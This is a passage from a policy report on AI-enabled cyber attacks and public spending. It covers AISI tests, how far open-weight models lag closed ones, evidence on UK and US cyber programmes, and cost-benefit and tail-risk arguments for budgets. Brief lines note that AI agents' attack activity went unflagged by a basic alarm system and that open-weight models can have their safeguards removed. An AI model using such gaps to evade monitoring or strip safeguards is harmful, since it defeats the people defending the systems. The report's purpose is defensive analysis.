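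AI can help with detection too, but the results depend on the equipment. AISI used AI models to find several configuration errors in its own cloud systems. A basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the AI agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one recognised some of the aggressive behaviour. Organisations with weak monitoring may therefore miss even attacks that are easy to detect, and auditors found weak monitoring in several of the British government's most important systems.

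Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders also have more to lose if an agent makes a mistake. It could wrongly shut down a hospital network, causing the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent fails loses a few pounds and can try again. Human checks reduce that danger but slow the response.

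### How much time defenders have

The strongest models are closed, so their makers control access and can add safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and its maker cannot recall it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months.

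AISI's estimates are similar. In July 2026 it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On single tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a closed model from February, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautioned at the time that open models might not repeat the large jumps of spring 2026, but by December one had. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI equalled a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months after the closed model came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

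OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models keep lagging closed ones by the gap Epoch AI estimates, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities will appear in May or June 2027. It could come sooner, because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy. Some attackers won't have to wait, since illegal resellers already offer access to closed models and a state may build or steal its own.

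Six or seven months is long enough to install overdue updates, restrict access and rehearse recovery from an attack. Companies could also complete all the first steps in Britain's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which take three months at most. But most large projects to replace legacy systems take longer, and so will new laws. The EU's security requirements for new products apply from December 2027, and Britain's cyber security bill is not expected to be enforced before 2028, according to The Record. By then, if downloadable models still trail closed ones by six or seven months, attackers will be able to download models as capable as the best closed ones of mid-2027.

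## Does public money reduce cyber risk?

Britain has funded national cyber strategies since 2011, long enough to ask what the money achieved. The government allocated £650 million to its 2011 strategy and £1.9 billion to the one for 2016 to 2021, and in 2021 it announced another £2.6 billion. The government's clearest targets were for its own computer systems, and it has missed them.

### Missed targets

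In January 2022 the Cabinet Office promised that the government's critical functions would be "significantly hardened" against cyber attack by 2025, and that the whole public sector would be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. The National Audit Office found in January 2025 that progress had been too slow to meet the 2025 target. A year later the government admitted that its approach had failed and called the 2030 target "not achievable".

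Nobody knows what attacks would have cost without the programme, so rising losses do not show that the government wasted the money. Suppose yearly losses rise from £5 billion to £8 billion during a programme. The programme saves £1 billion a year if losses would otherwise have reached £9 billion, and nothing if they would have reached £8 billion anyway. The recorded losses are the same in both cases.

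The three sums come to £5.15 billion, or about £370 million a year if the government spread them evenly from 2011 to 2025. To pay for itself, the spending only needed to cut Britain's yearly losses by 1.6% at the top of the estimated range (£23 billion) or 9% at the bottom (£4 billion). The available counts are too crude to reveal a change that small. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, the number of attacks that victims reported to the NCSC fell by 3%, while the number of breaches that central government reported to the privacy regulator rose by 75%.

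Part of the money was probably never spent on security work. Departments got £1.3 billion of the £2.6 billion for cyber security and legacy systems. By January 2023 they had funded the most urgent work, but some then cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. In March 2024 they had no fully funded plans for 120 of their 228 legacy systems.

In January 2025, the central team in charge of the 2022 strategy still had no full framework for evaluating it, so it could not show which measures worked. The auditors also found that delivery was slow. Neither finding establishes whether the measures work in organisations that adopt them. Several individual programmes offer better evidence on that.

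### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate, requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. A firm assesses itself and submits its answers for review. For the higher level, an assessor also tests the firm's systems.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) found that, in technical tests, the controls work well against remote attacks that use widely available tools. In a 2015 test, they dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could reach from the internet. But threats have changed since then. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) notes that more sensitive data is now on smartphones and in cloud services, and that low-skilled gangs can buy ransomware as a service.

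Insurance claims are the best evidence from real firms. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate.

These figures compare certified firms with firms that chose not to certify, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms and careless firms make five. If only careful firms certify, certified firms will make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate changes nothing. Many organisations do certify by choice. CyberSmart, which sells cyber security services, reports in its *Cyber Essentials statistics* that about 71% of certificates in the year to June 2026 went to organisations that gave a reason of their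 own, and 29% followed a requirement from a customer, insurer or other body.

Self-selection matters less when someone other than the firm decides that it should certify. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to certify and then had around 80% fewer incidents. But without a comparison group of similar uncertified firms, it is hard to know how much of that fall came from certification.

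DSIT's evaluation does not settle the question either. Its contractor surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It asked how confident they were in their security instead of comparing how often attacks succeeded, because attacks can be rare and victims may not disclose them. Among certificate holders, 82% trusted the controls to protect them against common threats, but the uncertified organisations were similarly confident about their own security. Holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, the scheme added little protection, though the controls themselves may still prevent attacks.

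A fairer test would offer free certification to a random half of a group of small firms and compare the two halves' claims. The scheme costs the government very little, so it could be worthwhile even if the true effect is far below 80%. Its main weakness is low take-up. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organisations were certified in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. In the year to June 2026, about 52% of large employers held a certificate, compared with only 1.4% of micro firms.

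### Active Cyber Defence

The NCSC's Active Cyber Defence programme provides free services that block common attacks on a large scale. Its takedown service finds fraudulent websites and asks their hosting companies to remove them. The people it protects do not have to sign up, so self-selection is not a problem when measuring its effect.

Professional Security reported that Britain's share of the world's visible phishing attacks fell from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017, after the programme began. The share had fallen to 2% by August 2019, according to ITPro's *NCSC blocked over 600 cyber attacks against UK businesses in 2019*. *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026), by Netcraft, the contractor that runs the takedowns, puts it at 1–2% today.

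Britain's share of the world's phishing sites allows a rough comparison with other countries, because a worldwide rise in phishing would not by itself change it. But it measures where criminals host their sites, not whom they rob. If a criminal moves a fake bank site from a British host to a foreign one, Britain's share falls even though British customers can still lose money.

The NCSC's dealings with one hosting company show that takedowns work and that criminals adapt. *Active Cyber Defence*, the NCSC's review of the programme's fifth year, reports that Namecheap hosted nearly 70% of the phishing campaigns that imitated the British government in January 2021. The NCSC showed the company how long those sites stayed online, and by April the median had fallen from 66 hours to less than two. Namecheap was already changing its procedures, so the NCSC may not have caused the whole drop.

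Criminals then began to move to other hosts, including one where the median time online was 417 hours. Across all hosts, the median for such campaigns fell from 21 hours in 2020 to 14 hours in 2021. The average in 2021 was still 140 hours, because a minority of sites stayed up much longer.

Criminals may also have changed targets. NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* found that attacks imitating the government fell by 17% from 2021, while attacks hosted elsewhere on British internet addresses grew by 26%. But attacks imitating the government had tripled during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway.

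Counts of blocked attacks are even harder to interpret. The takedown service removed 2.7 million campaigns in 2021, up from 0.7 million in 2020, mainly because it spent more of the year pursuing two common kinds of scam. A newer service, Share and Defend, helps internet providers block harmful websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts* reported almost a billion blocked visits in under a year, but nobody knows how many of those visits would have cost someone money.

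### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a catalogue of security flaws that attackers were already using. *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalogue, required federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw by a set date, usually within three weeks for newer entries. Agencies could not opt out, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

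The order seems to have worked. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations. Agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. Organisations met the deadlines for only 40% of flaws on average, which implies a rate of about 65% for the agencies.

The organisations outside the order are an imperfect comparison group, because federal agencies may already have been quicker before 2021. The scans also covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, and only internet-facing systems.

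Edwards found that organisations took 175 days to fix half of the catalogued flaws, compared with 621 days for other flaws. This is weaker evidence that the catalogue speeds up fixes, since organisations have good reason to fix serious flaws quickly whether or not CISA lists them. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reported that when Bitsight compared flaws of similar severity, organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

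These results measure repairs and don't show how many break-ins were prevented. A faster repair prevents a loss only if someone would have attacked in the time saved. That is much more likely for catalogued flaws than for most others, because CISA found that attackers were using fewer than 4% of all known flaws. An agency that fixes those first can remove much of the danger with relatively little work.

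Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service scans 6,000 public bodies and tells them how to fix the flaws it finds. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (February 2026) reports that the service cut the median repair time from 50 days to 8 for flaws in the system that directs users to websites, and from 53 days to 32 for other flaws.

The service scans these bodies whether or not they are keen on security, so self-selection is a smaller concern. But the figures only compare repair times before and after the service began, and it is unclear what the earlier figures measure. The government says that flaws could previously go unnoticed for nearly two months, but it also says that repair times are measured from when an organisation receives an alert.

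### What limits the return on more money

Spending more on security tools achieves little without staff to use them. According to the National Audit Office, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. In several departments, more than half of these posts were vacant. Temporary staff made up 70% of the specialists who design secure systems. Departments blamed low salaries and slow civil service recruitment.

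The government launched a Cyber Profession in February 2026 with apprenticeships, training and clearer career paths. Joe Jarnecki of RUSI expected such a profession to make the jobs more attractive but said the government could not match private salaries. Higher pay would fill posts faster, although it could simply draw specialists away from hospitals or water companies. Training takes longer but increases the total number of specialists.

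The government also spent nearly half of its £4.7 billion of IT spending in 2019 on keeping legacy systems running. That is more than £2 billion in one year, close to the entire £2.6 billion it announced for cyber in 2021. Under its January 2026 plan, the government aims to list these systems and manage their risks instead of replacing them all at once. Jamie MacColl of RUSI argued that a lack of more funding for replacement limits how far the centre of government can raise standards.

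Government budgeting and procurement move more slowly than the cyber threat grows. By August 2024, departments had agreed plans to fix their most urgent weaknesses, but they could not confirm full funding until the Spending Review ended in June 2025. If the cyber capabilities of AI models double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, they would double twice during such a wait. The government also lists outdated funding models and fragmented buying power among the causes of its weak security.

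Many known flaws go unfixed. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* summarises the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. According to Tenable, organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of catalogued flaws they had to fix rose by nearly 50%.

Together, these figures suggest that repair capacity hardly changed. An organisation that fixed 38 of 100 flaws in the first year would have fixed about 39 of 150 in the next. If its staff are already working at full capacity, a scanner that finds 50 more flaws only adds to the list of unfixed ones, unless it helps staff choose the most dangerous flaws to fix first.

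### Do AI tools remove these limits?

AI has made it much easier to find and repair software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which offered prizes for systems that do both without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

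Because the organisers planted the flaws, they could count the ones the systems missed, which is impossible with unknown flaws in ordinary software. But no group of human experts worked on the same code with the same budget for comparison. The teams also chose to enter and qualified for the final, so their results are weak evidence about the tools an ordinary department could buy.

Software makers benefit first, but the organisations that use their software then have more updates to test and install. AI might help with that too, though the low repair rates Verizon reported suggest it had not yet solved the problem for most organisations.

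CISA has responded by setting stricter priorities. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the agency linked its new order of June 2026 to AI, which increases the number of known flaws and leaves less time to fix them. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists four tests for how urgent a flaw is:

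- whether the affected system is open to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue
- whether attackers can automate its use
- how much control it gives them

CISA (2026) requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days but lets them defer those that pose less risk. This makes better use of scarce staff but does not add any. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timetable, so it is too early to know whether they can meet it. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave suppliers the same deadline to adopt matching rules. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, a serious gap for legacy systems.

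AI could also relieve staff shortages by sorting alerts and testing updates, and might make old programs cheaper to rewrite. No one yet knows whether it does so in government. Britain could find out by introducing its Cyber Shield in randomly chosen departments first and comparing their repair times and incidents with those of departments still waiting for it.

### Which spending has the best support

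| Programme | Comparison | Did participants choose to join? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US repair deadlines | Organisations outside the order | No | Agencies 63% more likely to meet deadlines |
| Cyber Essentials | Organisations with the same insurance but no certificate | Mostly | 80–92% fewer claims |
| UK takedown service | Phishing hosted in other countries | No | UK share of phishing down from 5.3% to 1–2% |
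| UK Vulnerability Monitoring Service | Repair times before the service | No | Median repair time down from 50 days to 8, or from 53 to 32 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | None | Yes | 54 planted flaws found, 43 repaired |

The case is strongest for fixing the flaws that attackers already use, with a deadline and enough staff to meet it. The American evidence has a comparison group and no self-selection, and the British repair times support the same conclusion. The case for basic controls is the next strongest. The insurance figures probably exaggerate their effect, but technical tests explain how they stop attacks. Takedowns are useful against common fraud, though criminals can move elsewhere.

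Spending on permanent staff and the replacement of legacy systems addresses the main obstacles to repair, but the evidence for it is less direct because none of these evaluations measured its effect on attacks. The case for funding AI tools that find more flaws is weaker unless the money also pays for people to fix them. None of the programmes has measured its effect on total national losses, so a government cannot yet calculate how much damage another £1 million would prevent.

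The NCSC already limits what it provides. Its *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* committed it to offering only services that the market cannot, and to handing over most of its successful new services within three years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025) reported that, for this reason, the NCSC would close two popular checking tools by the end of March 2026 and move the resources to new work.

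## How to judge whether spending is proportionate

Governments have to set budgets even without that figure. Ministers and their critics use several tests of proportionality, which can justify very different sums against the same danger. The tests are easier to compare for an invented country with a GDP of £3,000 billion. It loses £9 billion a year to cyber attacks, and half of that, £4.5 billion, is AI-added risk.

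### Shares of GDP and of AI spending

A fixed share of GDP, like NATO's 5% target, is easy to announce and check, and it can stop allies from leaving the cost to each other. But it doesn't adjust spending to the danger. At 0.01% of GDP, the invented country would spend £300 million a year on cyber defence against AI. That budget would rise to £309 million if the economy grew by 3%, even if attackers were no better than before, but would stay at £300 million if the AI-added risk doubled and the economy didn't grow.

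Setting safety spending as a share of AI research spending at least ties it to the technology that creates the danger. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that training bigger models will not solve problems such as unpredictable behaviour in new situations, so these problems need research of their own.

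That is a good argument for more safety research, but it does not show that a third is the right amount, and the sum depends on which budget the third is taken from. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. A third of the government's yearly average is about $0.6 billion, and a third of the private investment is about $95 billion, although much of that investment does not pay for research.

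Shares of computing power (compute) have the same weakness. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require AI companies to use a set percentage of their compute for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then on making superintelligent AI safe (Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). If a company's compute grows fourfold after such a pledge, 20% of the old total is 5% of the new one.

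A company can also meet a quota by relabeling other research as safety research. Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart when the other research makes models more capable, and that genuine safety work can also increase capabilities. In Gan's model of a single AI company, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. This exception matters because research that speeds up capabilities is what a company would most like to count toward the quota.

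Some governments avoid the problem by not naming a figure. The meeting behind the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aimed to make investment in safety research keep pace with AI capabilities, but nobody can check whether it does without a unit for measuring each. Even a very large share of research spending also would not replace a water company's legacy system.

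### Expected loss, risk registers and the legal test

Expected loss measures the danger directly, but it works better as a ceiling on spending than as a budget. Under Gordon and Loeb's limit, the invented country should spend at most 37% of the £4.5 billion that AI adds to its expected loss, or about £1.7 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats spending above a third of expected loss as over-insurance, and adds that an organisation needs records of what its AI agents did before it can estimate their expected harm. Spending below the ceiling can still be wasteful, because expected loss does not show how much harm the last £100 million prevented.

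Governments also rank dangers. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment. Officials separately score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, based on a reasonable worst case. For cyber attacks and other deliberate acts, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the targets' vulnerability, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

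The scores are too coarse for setting a budget. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from an earlier edition, scores any likelihood from 5% to 25% as 4. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 24%, the score would stay at 4, but a rise from 4% to 6% would raise it to 4.

The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register puts a pandemic and a cyber attack on water infrastructure in the same likelihood band, 5–25%. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the pandemic's impact "catastrophic", the highest score. The water attack is rated "moderate", which Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Yet in the same edition, officials raised the general failure of water infrastructure to catastrophic after finding that it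 would harm other essential services much more than they had expected. The score for an attack therefore depends heavily on which version of the attack officials choose to describe.

Two risks with the same likelihood score may not be equally likely in a given year, because the scores may cover different periods. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that an earlier edition considered malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. A 5–25% chance over two years is about 2.5–13% a year, while the same chance over five years is about 1–6% a year. If those periods still apply, a cyber attack is more than twice as likely in any one year as a pandemic with the same stated chance within that band. Professional Security criticised the two-year period as too short and warned that past frequencies are often a poor guide to future events.

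A risk register can help a government notice a danger it has neglected. But it ranks dangers without including the cost of reducing them, so extra money may be better spent on something other than the worst risk on the list.

Lawyers use a different test of proportionality. When a state restricts people's rights, European courts ask whether the measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim, necessary if no equally effective alternative would burden people less, and balanced if the burden is not greater than the aim justifies. The test also helps in judging free repairs for a profitable power company. The repairs are suitable if they remove real weaknesses, but providing them free is unnecessary if the government could require the company to pay.

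Courts developed the proportionality test to restrain governments that do too much. A government that spends nothing on cyber defence restricts nobody's rights, so it passes. The test can also rule out a bad programme without showing whether a good one should get £200 million or £400 million.

### A worked budget

The remaining factor is marginal risk reduction. Suppose the invented country is considering two measures that each cost £200 million a year. The first would pay staff to repair flaws that attackers already use, which would cut the AI-added risk by 10%, or £450 million. The second would pay for round-the-clock monitoring, which would cut the risk by a further 3% of the original amount, or £135 million. The government should buy the repairs but not the monitoring, because the monitoring would cost more than the value of the risk it removes.

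Together, the two measures prevent £585 million of losses for £400 million, so the programme as a whole looks worthwhile. Judging them only together would hide the fact that the monitoring costs £65 million more than it saves.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a cyber disaster that would cost £90 billion, which the £9 billion of ordinary losses leaves out. The expected loss from this disaster is £900 million a year. If monitoring lowers the chance from 1% to 0.9%, it prevents another £90 million of expected loss a year. That raises the total benefit of monitoring to £225 million, which is enough for it to pass.

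The result changes again if AI adds only £2.25 billion to ordinary losses, half the earlier £4.5 billion. Monitoring then saves £67.5 million in ordinary losses and £90 million in losses from the disaster. Monitoring fails the test because these savings total only £157.5 million.

| Assumptions | Benefit of repairs (cost £200m) | Benefit of monitoring (cost £200m) | What to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
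| AI adds £4.5bn, no disaster | £450m | £135m | Repairs |
| AI adds £4.5bn, 1% chance of a £90bn disaster | £450m | £225m | Repairs and monitoring |
| AI adds £2.25bn, 1% chance of a £90bn disaster | £225m | £157.5m | Repairs |

The repairs pass in every case, even though we assume they do nothing about the disaster. Ministers who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree on the first £200 million and disagree only about the monitoring.

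They can also work out how likely the disaster would have to be to change their minds. If AI adds £4.5 billion, monitoring is worth buying when the yearly chance of the disaster is above about 0.7%. If AI adds £2.25 billion, the chance has to be above about 1.5%. Nobody can measure this probability precisely, but it is easier to discuss whether it is nearer 0.5% or 2% than whether spending is "proportionate".

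The example counts only the losses AI adds, which can make a measure look worse than it is. If monitoring also prevented 3% of the losses from attacks without AI, it would save 3% of the full £9 billion, or £270 million. It would then pass even without counting the disaster, whatever share of the £9 billion was due to AI. That share matters most for tools that work only against AI-assisted attacks.

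A strict version of the test would favour measures with small, visible benefits, because officials can count repaired flaws more easily than avoided disasters. Martin and Pindyck also showed that very large programmes against different catastrophes affect each other's value, so the test is reliable only for budgets that are small compared with the economy.

### Why military budgets resist this method

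A similar calculation is harder for the armed forces because the result depends on how a rival responds. Suppose spending £200 million a year on AI-guided drones would lower the yearly chance of a £300 billion war from 1% to 0.9%. The expected loss would fall by £300 million, which is more than the drones cost. But if the rival buys more missiles in response and the chance falls only to 0.95%, the benefit is £150 million, which is less than the cost. If the rival sees the drones as preparation for an attack and the chance rises to 1.05%, the expected loss increases by £150 million, in addition to the £200 million spent.

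Richardson's equations describe how rival countries react to each other's military spending, but they do not give the probability of war. A 1% yearly chance means one war in 100 years on average, and a 0.9% chance means one in 111. No country has a record long enough to tell the two apart, so the probabilities in a military budget are guesses. Cybercriminals also adapt to defences, but a government can count their attacks every year and correct its estimates.

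A greater danger may not make rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, a larger potential disaster means the technology must be more valuable to justify the risk of deploying it. But it does not weaken the incentive to deploy first, because both sides suffer the disaster whichever of them causes it. As the potential disaster grows, rivals therefore rush ahead against their own interests in a wider range of cases. This result assumes that the leader and the follower suffer equally. A state that expected to escape the worst of the disaster, or to be blamed for it, might behave differently.

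A defence ministry could still state its guesses. The drones are worth their cost if they lower the yearly chance of war by at least about 0.07 percentage points. Parliament could then ask why the ministry expects a reduction that large, and whether its estimate allows for the rival's response.

### Weitzman, Nordhaus and extreme disasters

A 1% chance of a £90 billion disaster was enough to reverse the decision on monitoring. Larger disasters are less likely, but they can add just as much to the expected loss. Suppose a £1 billion disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the expected annual loss is £100 million. If each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster a hundred times less likely, £10 billion disasters add £10 million, £100 billion disasters add £1 million, and an analyst can safely ignore anything larger. If each increase makes a disaster only ten times less likely,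 every further size adds another £100 million. If it makes a disaster only five times less likely, each size adds twice as much as the one before, and the total depends almost entirely on the largest disaster the analyst includes.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made a general argument, with climate change as the main example, that ignorance makes the tails of a distribution fatter. A tail is fat if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse. If losses followed a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a loss at least five standard deviations above the average would be about 1 in 3.5 million. If an analyst had to estimate the average and spread from ten observations, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. More data help, but they mostly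 improve estimates of common events, because extreme ones rarely appear in the record.

Weitzman combined this with the ordinary assumption that losing £1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. As disasters get worse, the value of each remaining pound can rise faster than the probability falls. The expected benefit of protection then has no upper limit, and society would give up everything it produces to remove the risk. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

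Weitzman did not recommend spending everything. An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming a limit on how bad a disaster could be or by putting a price on the survival of civilisation. The answer then depends on that choice, which nobody can check against experience. Results from models of extinction caused by AI also depend on such choices. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, people would give up 70% or more of their yearly consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

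The theorem does not apply where the possible damage has a known limit, as it does in most cyber attacks. A retailer cannot lose more than it owns, and the harm to its customers and suppliers is also limited. But Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" with pandemics and nuclear proliferation among the few dangers that might be comparable to catastrophic climate change, though he considered climate change the most worrying.

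The Yale economist William Nordhaus thought the conditions for the theorem were too special. His paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gave the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a strike were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them would be extremely expensive.

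Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail makes the value of protection unlimited only if people dislike risk strongly enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, *k* measures how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse, α measures how strongly people dislike risk, and α must be at least *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* from economic data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per head fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. Most estimates of *k* were around 4, but the worst disasters gave about 2.4. Even with the lower figure, α would have to be at least about 3.4, and Weitzman suggested 2 as a realistic value.

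These data are good evidence about wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once, because the countries in the sample could still trade with the rest of the world and get help from it. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of the criticism with a similar argument, that past data cannot rule out unprecedented extremes.

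Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who finds both sides equally convincing should lean towards the more worried one. If one expert puts an expected loss at £100 million and another at £10 billion, and each is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is about £5 billion, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. The argument is sound if both experts have good reasons for their estimates, but it also gives more influence to anyone who offers a larger number without evidence.

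Nordhaus's most useful point for budgets is that a danger justifies more spending only if policy can reduce it. If no affordable measure could stop the largest asteroids, their danger would be no reason to spend more on asteroid defence. The same applies to monitoring in the invented country. Suppose there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a £900 billion disaster, which adds £900 million to the expected loss. If monitoring cuts that chance by a tenth, its total benefit rises to £315 million, or to £247.5 million when AI adds only £2.25 billion, and monitoring passes in both cases. If monitoring does nothing to prevent or limit this disaster, the earlier results don't change.

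Dethier, a philosopher of science, argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. For cyber budgets, a reasonable compromise is to use cost-benefit analysis for ordinary attacks and show separately how the result changes when the analyst adds larger disasters that the money could prevent.

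### Budgets that adjust

When the case for a measure depends on an uncertain danger, a government can approve the money but release it only if set warning signs appear. Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar approach for regulation, with strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They also wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, which name the safety measures a company will take if its models show particular dangerous abilities.

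The invented government could fund repairs now and hold back the £200 million for monitoring. It might release the money if two of these signs appeared within a year:

- an AI model broke into a test network while a trained security team was defending it
- attackers began to exploit new flaws faster than public bodies could repair them
- confirmed break-ins at power and water companies passed a set number

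A good sign that more spending is needed is hard to manipulate and closely related to the danger. The total number of reported breaches is a poor sign because it also rises when organisations become more willing to report them. Someone other than the ministry or agency that would receive the money should decide whether a sign has appeared. The government should also choose signs that would lead it to end the spending, such as two years in which monitoring caught no serious attack that cheaper tools had missed.

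Warning signs are useful only if they come early enough to act on. Weitzman made this objection to waiting for more evidence on climate change, because about 70% of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after ten years and about 20% after a thousand. Cyber defences can be changed much faster, but some still take years. A government can buy more software licences in weeks, while training specialists and replacing old systems takes years. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months, which is enough time to buy licences but not to train specialists or replace old systems.

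Suppose training enough specialists takes three years and costs £100 million, and a new kind of attack would cost the country £150 million a year until they were ready. If the government trains them now, it pays £100 million whether or not the attacks come. If it waits and the attacks come, it pays the same £100 million and the country loses £450 million over the three years. Training now is cheaper on average if the chance of the attacks is above about 18%, even if the specialists have no other work. In practice, they could fill some of the vacant posts that already slow repairs.

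Bengio and colleagues believe that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon, and they want governments to build technical expertise before they need it. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, also supports some preparation despite substantial uncertainty, partly because a sudden backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

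Safety research may gain even more from an early start, because a method discovered today can reduce every later danger. In Gan's model, an AI company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. Moving extra compute from customers to safety research, and concentrating it early in that period, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested, which also takes compute from capability research. Gan presents the figures as a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they are better evidence for spending early than for spending any particular amount.

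Early spending still needs regular review, or a temporary programme can become permanent without ever having worked. The invented government expected repairs to cut the AI-added risk by 10%, but they would pay for themselves with any cut above 4.4%, or above 8.9% if AI adds only £2.25 billion. A yearly review should check whether the repairs have passed these thresholds. The government could not tell from total losses, because the expected saving of £450 million is only 5% of the £9 billion total. It would learn more by staggering the introduction of the repairs, an approach that could also test Britain's Cyber Shield. If the repairs fell short, it could move the money to another measure the following year, even if the danger from AI had grown.

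## Should public debate match the risk?

Public debate about a danger doesn't have to grow with the money spent on it, because an expensive measure, such as replacing a water company's legacy system, can raise few questions of principle. Deciding whether AI may advise leaders on using nuclear weapons raises many such questions, even though the decision costs little.

### What a calculation leaves open

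Large budgets need voters' consent because people have to give something up to pay for them. Britain's £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre is less than £2 per person. The 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline would be almost £7,000 per person a year, and no government could raise that for long without broad support.

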